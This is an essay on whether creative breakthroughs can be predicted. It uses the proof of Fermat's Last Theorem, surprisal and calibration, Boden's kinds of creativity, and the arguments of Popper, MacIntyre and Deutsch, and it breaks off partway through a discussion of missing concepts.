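# Can creative breakthroughs be predicted, and what does the answer mean for forecasting AI?

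## What can be predicted about a breakthrough

A creative breakthrough is a new and valuable idea, proof, theory or invention that changes what others in its field can do. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether anyone can foresee one. This matters because governments plan around technologies that do not exist yet, and people who forecast AI have to guess how soon researchers will find ideas they lack. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing different kinds of prediction. For example, someone can predict that a disease will be cured within twenty years without predicting which molecule will cure it.

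A forecaster can try to predict six things about a breakthrough: whether it will happen, when, who will make it, by what route, its exact content, and its effect. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good case for distinguishing these, because the mathematicians close to it have talked freely about what they did and did not expect.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, seen from 1990

Around 1637 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He claimed to have a proof but never wrote it down. Andrew Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof in June 1993, learned that autumn that it contained an error, repaired it in September 1994 and published it in 1995. We can ask what a forecaster could have predicted in 1990, three years before the announcement.

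By then, mathematicians had linked Fermat's theorem to a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and modular forms, which are functions with an extraordinary number of symmetries. The modularity conjecture, proposed by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s, holds that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form. *Fermat, Taniyama-Shimura-Weil and Andrew Wiles, Part I* (Rognes, 2016) sketches how the conjecture bears on Fermat's theorem. Gerhard Frey used a hypothetical counterexample to the theorem, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, to build the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that this curve cannot come from a modular form. If the modularity conjecture is true, the curve cannot exist, and neither can the counterexample. Proving the conjecture for a class of curves that includes Frey's would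 therefore prove Fermat's theorem.

A number theorist in 1990 therefore had good grounds for believing the theorem. Barry Mazur's *Number Theory as Gadfly* (1991), which grew out of a talk in May 1989, mentioned extensive evidence for the modularity conjecture and noted that mathematicians had already proved Fermat's claim for odd exponents below 150,000. It was harder to expect a proof of the full theorem, which had gone unproved for three and a half centuries, but it was reasonable to think that somebody would prove it one day.

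The date of the proof was harder to predict. In the television documentary NOVA's *The Proof* (1997), John Coates, who had supervised Wiles as a research student, recalled thinking that he would probably not see the modularity conjecture proved in his lifetime. Ribet put himself among the vast majority who thought it inaccessible. Wiles said in the interview NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that the methods he needed might have been a hundred years away. All three were speaking after the event, when long odds make a better story, and none gave a numerical estimate. But their recollections agree, and a popular account from the Abel Prize (2021) describes the same consensus during Wiles's boyhood, that a proof was well beyond the available conceptual tools.

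Almost nobody could have predicted that Wiles would prove the theorem. He worked in secret from 1986 and, according to his Abel Prize biography (2016), confided only in his wife, Nada. NOVA reports that he also told two Princeton colleagues near the end, Nick Katz in January 1993 and then Peter Sarnak. Until he heard the news, Sarnak wondered whether Wiles had gone quiet because he had run out of ideas. So in 1990, Nada was the only person besides Wiles who could have given a decent answer to "by whom", and she didn't need to follow the mathematics to do so.

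After Ribet's result, everyone in the field knew that proving modularity would be enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Beyond that, the experts were guessing about the route. Mazur suggested in a footnote that progress might come from differential geometry, partial differential equations, representation theory, complex analysis, algebraic geometry, or perhaps ideas from physics. A list that long amounts to admitting that he did not know. It was partly right, since the finished proof uses algebraic geometry throughout. But it omitted Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory in which Wiles had trained and which the repaired proof needed. It also omitted the deformation theory of Galois representations (algebraic objects that can stand in for elliptic curves), although, as Katz pointed out to NOVA, using that theory was Mazur's own idea.

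Wiles did not know the route either. By about 1990 he had found a way to count modular forms against Galois representations, but he got stuck trying to finish the argument with Iwasawa theory. In the summer of 1991 Coates told him about a new paper by Matthias Flach, and Wiles dropped his old approach to extend Flach's method. The error of 1993 was in that extension. On 19 September 1994, while trying to work out why the method failed, he saw that the obstacle was exactly what his abandoned Iwasawa approach had been missing.

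If the author did not know how the argument would go, nobody knew what would be in the roughly 130 pages that were eventually published.

Even when Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, he was mistaken about what a correct proof would contain. But the statement to be proved had been fixed since 1637, which makes the theorem a favorable case for forecasters. By contrast, nobody could have asked when the modularity conjecture would be proved before Taniyama proposed a version of it.

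The experts did have firm views about the effect. Mazur wrote that the truth of the theorem had no direct application, even within number theory, and Sarnak and John Conway told NOVA much the same. Yet the Abel Prize citation of 2016, which Rognes reproduces, credits Wiles with "opening a new era in number theory". A prize citation is praise, not a measurement, but the two judgements are compatible because the theorem had no particular consequences on its own, while a great deal of other mathematics depended on the modularity conjecture, as Mazur's article also makes plain. A number theorist in 1990 who knew this could have forecast a large effect within mathematics without knowing when the breakthrough would come or who would make it. The public effect was harder to predict, and Coates found the flood of calls from journalists totally unexpected.

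### Measuring surprise

A person can be sure that a breakthrough will come and still be astonished by it when it does, without contradicting the rules of probability.

A predictor's prior model is everything she believes before an event, including the possibilities she can represent and the probability she gives to each. If she gave an event probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p, measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and an event she was certain would happen has a surprisal of zero.

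The surprisal of an event depends on who is predicting it. In the spring of 1993, Conway saw Wiles and Katz huddled over a coffee table in the Princeton common room and had no idea what they were working on. Katz knew because Wiles had told him in private. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Katz gave a probability of 1/2 to Wiles announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that year, and that Conway would have given it 1/1024. The announcement then carried 1 bit of surprisal for Katz and 10 bits for Conway, and the 9-bit difference came from what Wiles had told Katz.

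Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1/2 to a proof arriving within thirty years and can imagine 1,024 equally likely routes to it, so each route gets probability 1/2048. If the proof arrives on time, the surprisal of its arrival is 1 bit, and the surprisal of its arrival by that particular route is 11 bits. The probability of a broad event is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could happen, so she can be fairly confident that the event will happen and still be surprised by how it happens. The exact text of the proof has an even higher surprisal, because each route allows many possible texts.

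A single surprise does not show that a forecaster is bad. A forecaster is calibrated if, over a long run of forecasts, 70 per cent of the events she calls 70 per cent likely happen, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. Coates's "probably not in my lifetime" could have come from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because some of the events such a forecaster calls improbable have to happen.

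A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose mathematicians will prove ten of 100 open conjectures in the coming decade. One forecaster gives every conjecture a 10 per cent chance. Another gives twenty of them a 50 per cent chance and the rest no chance, and the ten that are proved are all among her twenty. Both are perfectly calibrated on this set. The total surprisal over the hundred outcomes is about 47 bits for the first forecaster and 20 bits for the second, and the difference measures how much more the second one knew.

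All of this assumes that the event had a probability. A predictor's hypothesis space is the set of possibilities to which she can assign one. Conway's included "Wiles proves Fermat's theorem," however small a probability he would have given it. A proof by way of modularity was outside the hypothesis space of a number theorist in the mid-1970s because, as Wiles told NOVA, no one at that time had any idea that the modularity conjecture had anything to do with Fermat. She had not thought of such a proof, so she had not assigned it even a low probability, and there is no p whose logarithm we can take.

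People use "unpredictable" for two different situations. Something is unpredictable in practice if actual forecasters cannot predict it with the data, concepts and computing power they have. In practice, Conway could not predict who would write the proof, although a frank answer from Nada Wiles would have told him. The date was even harder to predict, because it depended on Flach's paper, which reached Wiles only in 1991, and on a sentence he happened to notice in one of Mazur's papers in May 1993. A survey of mathematicians in 1990 would not have revealed either of these.

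Something is unpredictable in principle if no predictor of a stated kind could predict it, whatever data and computing power that predictor had. The claim therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the kind of predictor. For example, a computer with unlimited time could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each is a valid formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Given suitable axioms, a proof exists, so a computer that started in 1990 would eventually have found one. Philosophers disagree about whether it would have predicted the proof or simply been the first to have it.

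### New to whom, and surprising in what way

The word "new" also needs a careful definition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological creativity) from ideas that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before (historical creativity). Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is psychologically creative but not historically creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

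Livingston's *Explicating ‘creativity’* gives an example from athletics. In the 1960s Richard Fosbury began to high-jump with his back to the bar, and he won Olympic gold that way in 1968. Debbie Brill, a Canadian jumper, independently developed a similar technique about two years after he did. Both were original, though only Fosbury was first. The distinction matters for testing predictions, because a prediction of an idea that is new to history can't be checked until somebody has the idea. If the idea is new only to the person or machine producing it, a tester can check the prediction against the version that already exists.

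Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity, each with its own kind of surprise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. It surprises us as an unlikely event does, and Boden compares it to a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. Taken at face value, those odds imply a probability of 1/101, or a surprisal of about 6.7 bits. Surprisal measures this kind of surprise well, provided that the forecaster included the combination among her hypotheses and gave it a low probability.

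Exploratory creativity happens inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought with its own rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) repeats her example of Dickens, who put seven adjectives before the noun when describing Scrooge. English grammar had always allowed this, but readers are surprised because they had not noticed. A forecaster already knows the rules from which such an idea follows, but she has not worked out all their consequences, and in a space as large as chess she never could.

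Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Nikolai Lobachevsky and others created non-Euclidean geometry by dropping Euclid's fifth axiom, about parallel lines. The surprise here is astonishment at an idea that was impossible under the old rules. The new idea is outside the hypothesis space of a forecaster who holds those rules fixed.

The line between exploring a space and transforming it is not sharp. Boden allows for small changes to a space, which she compares to adding roof extensions in a village, as well as large ones, which she compares to re-routing the motorway. Wiles's proof obeyed every rule of mathematical proof, so by that standard it was exploration. But it also joined two subjects that had once seemed unrelated, and it used a way of counting that other specialists had looked for and missed. Its classification depends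 on which rules are taken to define the space. Anyone who argues that a breakthrough was unpredictable because it was transformational therefore needs to say which rules it broke.

An older view attributes the difficulty to the creator. Immanuel Kant, writing about art in 1790, held that genius does not work by following rules and that nobody can teach or learn it. He also held that geniuses cannot give the rule by which they work; in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, genius is mysterious even to them. Wiles told NOVA something similar, that he sometimes had to find something completely new and that where it comes from is a mystery. But Kant's claim is about what creators can report about themselves. A rule might still exist, and an observer might still be able to predict something, as Nada Wiles could when she named the likely author without any rule for producing proofs.

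Whether anyone can predict the content of a new idea remains disputed. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre defended different forms of the view that nobody can predict a new idea in full before someone has it, because whoever made the prediction would already have the idea. The opposing view is that a breakthrough surprises a predictor only because they lacked the information, concepts or computing power to predict it.

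## The argument that predicting an idea requires already having it

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, arrived at this argument while attacking Marxism. His wider target was historicism, his name for the view that social scientists should aim to predict history and can do so by finding its laws or trends. In a preface dated July 1957 to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he admitted that the book had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. He then offered a refutation in five steps. In the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972), they run roughly as follows:

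1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at just such a theory, so it fails.

Few people dispute step 1. The philosopher McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Later discoveries about farming, land management and population control proved him wrong. The example supports step 1 better than step 2, because Malthus's failure to foresee those discoveries doesn't show that he couldn't have.

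Popper thought some social prediction was still possible. An economist, for example, can predict that certain events will follow under certain conditions. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in his view, they can do this because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human society is neither.

The evidence for step 1 comes from the past. To apply it to the next century, Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and keep changing history. That is a trend, and he held that trends cannot support predictions, since they may reverse when conditions change. His best defence is to claim only that nobody can predict history for as long as knowledge keeps growing and changing it, which still counts against Marxist predictions.

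The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing in itself because, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

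The objection is sound but limited. If an important idea will first occur to someone in 2040, then nobody has it today, but this doesn't mean that nobody could. If somebody did have it today, it would no longer count as an idea first thought of in 2040, and the definition would still be satisfied.

Popper can answer part of this. He never claimed that logic alone proves that knowledge will grow, and his sentence about tomorrow's knowledge begins with an "if". People have made a great many discoveries that nobody anticipated, as Mises Wire agrees, so we should expect more. But this answer replaces a logical impossibility with an inference from past experience, and Popper rejected inferences of that kind. He also conceded that his sentence was not a proof, and relied on a separate, more complicated argument for that.

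### Predicting one's own results

Popper's separate argument is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He says a predictor that tries will get the answer only after the event, too late to count as a prediction.

A simple case makes the argument plausible. Suppose that at nine in the morning we ask a computer what result it will print at noon. If its only method is to run all the steps it would take between nine and noon, at the usual speed, it won't have the answer before noon.

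However, some computers can predict their own results. A machine scheduled to spend three hours adding every whole number from 1 to n can instead multiply n by n + 1 and halve the product, which gives the same result within a minute. A machine that always prints zero can predict all of its output. So the claim can be, at most, that no predictor can foresee all of its own results. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) summarises Popper in this weaker form, as denying that anyone within the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. To conclude that a particular breakthrough is unpredictable, Popper would need a further premise, that no shortcut leads to it.

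He first attempted the proof in a two-part paper of 1950 and later said he was dissatisfied with it. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) find three arguments in the 1950 paper. Two of them depend on a physical machine's inability to describe its own act of describing, or to store enough information about itself. They set aside these limits on memory and measurement because they want to know what limits would remain if a predictor had all the memory and speed it could use.

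The other argument draws on Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms that a machine could list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency. Popper argued that a computer cannot say in advance whether, at some later time, it will be able to answer a question of Gödel's type about the consistency of the information it then holds. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a better predictor that refuses mathematical questions and prints an error message, which is perfectly predictable.

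This repair works for a machine that forecasts votes or planets. It works less well if we want to forecast mathematics, since a machine that doesn't accept mathematical questions can never predict a mathematical result. Even so, Popper's use of Gödel's theorem yields one peculiar question that the machine can't settle in advance, and a proof such as Wiles's need not answer a question of that kind.

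Popper published a fuller version in *The Open Universe: An Argument for Indeterminism* (1982). According to *Popper on Determinism* (2010), he considered his criticism of determinism crucial to his defence of human freedom and creativity. McDonough attributes Popper's confidence in step 2 to his belief that the world is less like a clock than a cloud, with no fixed laws driving history forward. If so, Popper could not use the impossibility of self-prediction to support indeterminism without circular reasoning. The logical argument is more interesting because it would apply even in a deterministic universe.

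### Predicting someone else's results

Even if people can't predict their own ideas, somebody else might be able to. Rummens and Cuypers approach this possibility through a puzzle that philosophers debated in the 1960s and 1970s. A computer must predict whether a voter will choose 0 or 1 and print its prediction by a fixed time. The voter sees the printout and always chooses the other number. More data or a faster processor would not help, because a correct prediction P would have to satisfy P = not-P, which is impossible.

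Nothing here is random. Suppose the computer fails to find a solution and prints 0 by default, and the voter then chooses 1. An observer outside the universe who knew its laws and initial state could predict both events. Even the computer could work out that it will print 0 and that the voter will choose 1, but it can't print a correct prediction because the voter chooses the opposite of whatever it prints.

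Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws of a deterministic universe already fix the computer's printed prediction P and the action A. The outside observer's prediction, P*, is not an event in that universe, so she can set it equal to A whatever A is. The computer's prediction is correct only if P equals A, and the laws may have fixed them at different values.

Every actual forecaster is part of the universe, but Rummens and Cuypers point out that forecasters inside it often manage well enough, provided that their predictions don't disturb what they are predicting. An astronomer's calculations have a gravitational effect on Jupiter, but she can safely ignore it. A forecaster who keeps quiet about a scientist's next move is in a similar position. The prediction may fail if it gets out and someone has a reason to defeat it. McDonough's example is Marx, who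 told capitalists in his books what would destroy them and so gave them time to change their ways.

Scientists rarely have that kind of reason to defy a prediction. Wiles, for example, started working on Fermat's theorem because of Ribet's result. A credible forecast that a problem is ready to be solved may well attract the person who solves it. Rummens and Cuypers also allow for this case. If the voter always does what the printout says, the equation becomes P = P and any prediction comes true.

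So a limit on predicting one's own ideas does not necessarily apply to other people's predictions of them. A geometry teacher can set a problem and write down the full proof that her best pupil will later find. The proof is psychologically creative in Boden's sense, but the teacher can predict it because she already knows it.

Popper anticipated this and extended his claim to whole "societies" of predictors who predict one another. If we count the teacher and the pupil as one society, that society already had the proof on Monday. Applied to humanity, the claim is that human beings collectively can't predict all the ideas that will be new to them. A visitor from a more advanced civilisation who already had those ideas could still predict them. So could a machine that simulated a creator's brain, although it would have the idea as soon as the simulated creator did.

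Takács, who traces the argument back to Popper's 1950 paper, goes further and denies that an omniscient predictor could exist even in an abstract, Platonic sense. Takács's reason is that a physical agent can't predict itself. This counts against a predictor who is part of the world it predicts, but it is less clear how it applies to Rummens and Cuypers's outside observer, whose predictions are not among the events she has to foresee.

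### MacIntyre's wheel

The best-known version of the argument doesn't involve computers. It appears in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), a book mainly about morality by the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. The chapter attacks managers' and social scientists' claim that they can predict how people will behave, and lists several reasons why they can't, including radical conceptual innovation.

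MacIntyre credits Popper with the example. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises with dismay that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. As premises, the argument is:

1. To predict an invention, one must say what the invention is.
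2. To say for the first time what a radically new thing is, is to invent it.
3. So whoever predicts a radically new invention has already made it.
4. Nobody can invent for the first time, later on, what someone has already invented.
5. So nobody can correctly predict the first invention of anything radically new.

MacIntyre's argument is stronger than Popper's in one respect. Popper restricted step 2 to rational or scientific methods, and McDonough argues that Popper's refutation therefore doesn't apply to Oswald Spengler, the German historian of civilisations, who claimed to grasp the destiny of the West by intuition. MacIntyre's conclusion applies whatever the method, so a Stone Age prophet who saw the wheel in a dream would still have invented it.

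It also differs from the puzzle about the voter, where the computer could have been right if it had kept its prediction secret. Secrecy doesn't help the Stone Age forecaster, because he has the idea himself whether or not he tells anyone.

Premise 1 is too strong because one can identify an invention by what it will do. "Someone will find a way for one ox to pull what four oxen can't drag" would have been a good Stone Age forecast of the wheel, even though it doesn't mention wheels. Mises Wire gives the modern example of people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. The writer attributes this objection to others and prefers the point about definitions, but this objection is more damaging because most technological forecasts identify inventions by what they will do.

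A description can fit exactly one thing without anyone knowing what that thing is. For example, mathematicians can prove that a very large number N is composite without finding any of its factors. "The smallest prime factor of N" then refers to a single number that nobody knows. Similarly, an astronomer in 1860 who spoke of "the theory that will explain Mercury's orbit" would have been referring to general relativity, which nobody could state until 1915.

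MacIntyre could reply that these forecasters described what a new idea would do without saying what the idea was. That is correct, but it means his conclusion applies only to predictions that spell out the new concept.

Premise 2 is doubtful for a different reason. In 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton proposed, in a letter to *Nature*, that television could use cathode-ray tubes for both sending and receiving. Philo Farnsworth transmitted an image with an electronic camera tube in 1927. Campbell-Swinton had the concept, but it would be odd to say that television existed from 1908 and that Farnsworth had nothing left to invent. Describing an invention is enough to complete it only if the sole difficulty was thinking of it.

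### Filling a gap in a pattern

Chemists and astronomers have predicted discoveries in remarkable detail, and two of their successes show how much content a forecaster can have in advance.

In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published predictions for an undiscovered element, eka-aluminium, that would fill the gap below aluminium in his periodic table. He interpolated between its neighbours to predict an atomic weight of about 68, a density about 5.9 times that of water, a low melting point, and an oxide with two atoms of the metal to every three of oxygen. In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7, melts at about 30°C and forms the predicted oxide. He first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested he check it, and a purer sample gave 5.9.

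Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit, and John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France independently worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune in September 1846 within about one degree of Le Verrier's position. Adams and Le Verrier had predicted where to point a telescope that year, but they were much less accurate about the orbit. Both put the planet's average distance from the Sun at more than 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is about 30.

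Neither case refutes MacIntyre, because neither involved a radically new concept. Astronomers already knew what a planet was, and chemists already knew about atomic weights and oxides. A defender of MacIntyre would say that the radical innovation was the periodic table itself, which Mendeleev had designed before he used its gaps to predict new elements.

The history of argon supports the defender. When Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced the gas in 1894, Mendeleev's table had no gap for it because the whole column of noble gases was missing. Mendeleev at first suspected that argon was a form of nitrogen. The pattern in his table had brought eka-aluminium into his hypothesis space, but not argon.

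But if MacIntyre's argument covers only radical innovations, we need to know which ones are radical. The wheel is not an obvious example, because people already had round things and things that turned, and the Stone Age forecaster explains it in words his friend already understands. Many breakthroughs fall between gallium and the periodic table in how new their concepts are, and we can't tell whether the argument applies to them until someone says how new a concept has to be.

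### Having an idea and knowing that it is right

Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit was also shifting in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. In 1859 he proposed that one or more unseen bodies circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for the planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. Some of Mendeleev's predictions also failed, including two elements lighter than hydrogen that he proposed in his old age.

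Le Verrier had as complete an idea of Vulcan as he had of Neptune, but he could not have known in 1846 that the search for Neptune would succeed and the search for Vulcan would fail. If observers in Berlin had failed to find Neptune, that would not have settled the matter either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that astronomers could have kept Newton's theory by claiming that the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids hid the planet.

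This matters for Popper's step 2, which is about knowledge. A forecaster can have an idea in full, think it 40 per cent likely to be true, and give the same probability that others will establish it within ten years. She is then predicting knowledge she doesn't yet have. Number theorists in 1990 were in this position with the modularity conjecture, which they could state but not prove.

Popper might answer that a forecaster with good enough scientific grounds for an idea already knows it. This answer is somewhat convincing for empirical claims, but it works badly in mathematics, where strong evidence for a claim is not a proof of it.

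If a forecaster instead states a new idea in full and turns out to be right, MacIntyre's speaker concludes that the discovery has already happened. Scientists don't apply a single rule for crediting discoveries. They credit Neptune largely to the men who calculated its position, but gallium to the man who found it in a piece of zinc ore rather than the man who predicted it. Seeing the object is not enough to earn credit. Galileo recorded Neptune in his notebooks in 1612 and 1613 but took it for a star.

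For a proof or a theory, it is natural to redate the idea to when it was predicted, since most of the work is in stating and justifying it. But if a defender redates every successful prediction, the argument becomes immune to counterexamples and also uninformative, because it no longer limits how early anyone can have an idea. A perfect predictor of mathematics would be the first to publish every theorem. Similarly, the computer that writes out every possible proof would have been the first to have the proof of Fermat's theorem, and the argument gives no reason to think it could not have been.

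### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, took up Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and changed its emphasis from what we can have in mind to what we can explain. Set out as premises, his reasoning is:

1. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation we already have.
2. Some future events depend on knowledge that nobody has yet created.
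3. No present explanation gives us the content of that knowledge, since otherwise we would have it already.
4. So anyone who claims to know how those events will turn out is prophesying, which is Deutsch's word for claiming to know what is not yet knowable.

Popper had used the word "prophecy" differently, to mean any unconditional forecast, and he considered the forecast of an eclipse a respectable prophecy. Deutsch calls it a prediction because it follows from a good explanation of how the planets move. The forecast of Neptune is a prediction for the same reason.

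Mendeleev's prediction of gallium is hard to reconcile with premise 1, because he had a pattern but no explanation of it. Chemists in 1871 could not say why properties recurred as atomic weight increased, and the electron was not discovered until 1897. Deutsch could call the periodic law a partial explanation, but then many extrapolations from a well-tested regularity would also count as predictions.

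The step to the conclusion also needs scrutiny, because events depend on unknown ideas to very different degrees. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on knowledge that nobody had in 1990, yet number theorists could reasonably expect a proof. If Deutsch rules out only claims to *know* what will happen, a forecaster can still give a probability of 60 per cent. But he would object to that too, because he writes that people in 1900 did not think the internet or nuclear power unlikely; they had not conceived of them at all. This objection is about which possibilities the forecaster considers, and it does not follow from the wheel example.

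### Which predictions the argument rules out

Of the six things a forecaster might predict about a breakthrough, the argument applies most directly to its exact content. Anyone who states a new idea in full already has it, so they cannot be right that nobody will have it until later. The argument does not rule out predicting part of an idea's content, as Mendeleev's figures show, or predicting the full content of an idea that is new only to someone else.

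A forecaster may correctly predict some of the steps to a breakthrough that rely on existing ideas, as Mazur did, but cannot predict the steps that depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

The argument does not rule out predicting whether a breakthrough will happen, when it will happen, or who will make it. To predict these, a forecaster only needs a way to identify the breakthrough, and naming the problem it solves is usually enough. If nobody can state the problem yet, she can't ask about that particular breakthrough, but she can still predict, for example, that within thirty years mathematicians will publish work that uses concepts nobody has today.

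Popper began with effects, since the course of history in his step 3 is largely the effect of new knowledge. His argument is strong when an effect depends on further ideas. A Stone Age forecaster who had thought of the wheel would still not have foreseen the water mill or the clock. But the forecaster could have predicted that people with carts would move heavier loads.

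## Whether surprise reflects only the predictor's ignorance

Popper and MacIntyre argued from what it is to have an idea. Their opponents argue from what it is to be surprised. On this view an idea that astonishes every physicist alive tells us something about physicists, and a predictor who knew more could have seen it coming. In steps, the argument is:

1. An event is surprising only relative to a model that gave it a low probability.
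2. Every breakthrough has causes that exist before it does.
3. A model that included those causes, and the laws they follow, would have given the breakthrough a higher probability. In a deterministic world, a complete model would have given it a probability of 1.
4. So a breakthrough surprises people only because of what they lacked.

The philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) defended something close to step 1 in *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments*. They thought an event could be called unpredictable only relative to particular information, just as a line can be called parallel only to another line. For example, someone can predict a lunar eclipse from the laws of celestial mechanics, some optics, and the positions and speeds of the bodies involved at a particular time, but not from the laws alone.

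Hempel and Oppenheim were criticizing the doctrine of emergence, which holds that nobody could have predicted certain properties of a whole from its parts. The English philosopher C. D. Broad had claimed in the 1920s that the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to study samples of it. Mendeleev is a counterexample, because in 1871 he predicted properties of germanium and several of its compounds, fifteen years before anyone had a sample. Hempel and Oppenheim argued that a property is emergent only relative to some body of information, so it can stop being emergent when chemists find a better theory.

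The strong form of step 3 comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every being at one instant, and could analyse all this information. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain".

The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in *Think Like Reality*, "There are no surprising facts, only models that are surprised by facts." He was criticizing people who call quantum physics weird, since the physics existed long before they did. He added that we should discard a model that consistently gives tiny probabilities to what happens.

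That advice applies only when another model would have predicted better. A fair lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, so every draw has a surprisal of about 23.7 bits, even for the best model anyone could have had beforehand. Yet hardly anyone is astonished by the winning numbers. *What Makes Something Surprising?* gives the example of its own abstract, which readers had no reason to expect would contain exactly 190 words, though nothing about that number is surprising. It argues that surprise also depends on a fact's significance to the person concerned. The ignorance argument accounts only for improbability.

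A more serious problem is that step 4 doesn't follow from step 1. Take the forecaster who could imagine 1,024 routes to a proof. For each route, there is a possible model that gives it a probability of 1, so one of these models will be right whichever route mathematicians take. The same is true of the lottery. Such a model therefore matters only if someone could have had a reason to choose it beforehand. Popper's sentence about tomorrow's knowledge was true by definition, and so is the reply to it, unless its defenders say what the better model would have contained.

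### Missing facts, undrawn conclusions and missing concepts

The intelligence Laplace imagined in his essay had to know the facts and be vast enough to analyse them. According to Harré, in *Pierre Simon de Laplace (1749-1827)*, Laplace saw ignorance of the initial conditions as the only obstacle to complete knowledge. That may have been his view of physics, but it leaves out the ability to do the calculation, which his essay also required.

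In *The Creative Mind*, Boden (2004) separates these two obstacles with the example of someone who treads on ninety-seven grains of sand on a rocky beach. Physicists can't predict where each grain will end up. They don't know details such as how worn the shoe is, and even if they knew them all, no available computer could work out all the interactions. But they can predict that none of the grains will fly five miles into the air.

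Other people's ideas surprise us in large part because we are missing facts. Conway lacked a fact about Wiles that Katz had. Boden remarks that even Dorothy Wordsworth did not know exactly which books Coleridge had read or which passages had struck him. The chemist August Kekulé connected the ring structure of benzene with snakes he saw in a daydream, and historians know about the snakes only because he mentioned them.

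But people can be surprised even when they have all the facts. In *Precis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) asks whether 3,591,471 is a prime number. Most readers don't know, although the answer needs only arithmetic they learned at school. The digits add up to 30, which is divisible by three, so the number is too, and it isn't prime.

Frank Morley's theorem is a more impressive case. Two lines divide each angle of a triangle into three equal parts. For each side of the triangle, the two lines closest to it, one from each end, meet at a point. In any triangle, the three meeting points form an equilateral triangle. This follows from the axioms of Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians had studied for more than two thousand years, but nobody is known to have noticed it before Morley did in 1899.

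The usual rules of probability handle this badly. They require anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. Even in Euclid's day, a perfectly coherent geometer would have given Morley's theorem a probability of 1, so its surprisal would have been zero. A real geometer asked about it in 1898 might have given it one chance in a hundred. Her surprise would have come from reasoning she had not done. She could have reduced it without finding a proof, by drawing half a dozen triangles and measuring them.

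Missing concepts are a different problem from missing facts or computing power. Boden describes a computer program that drew acrobats in fairly realistic poses. It could draw an acrobat with one arm hidden behind somebody else, but it could never draw a one-armed acrobat, because its rules did not represent the number of arms as a separate value that could be changed. More facts about acrobats or a faster processor would not have helped. Somebody had to change how the program represented a body.

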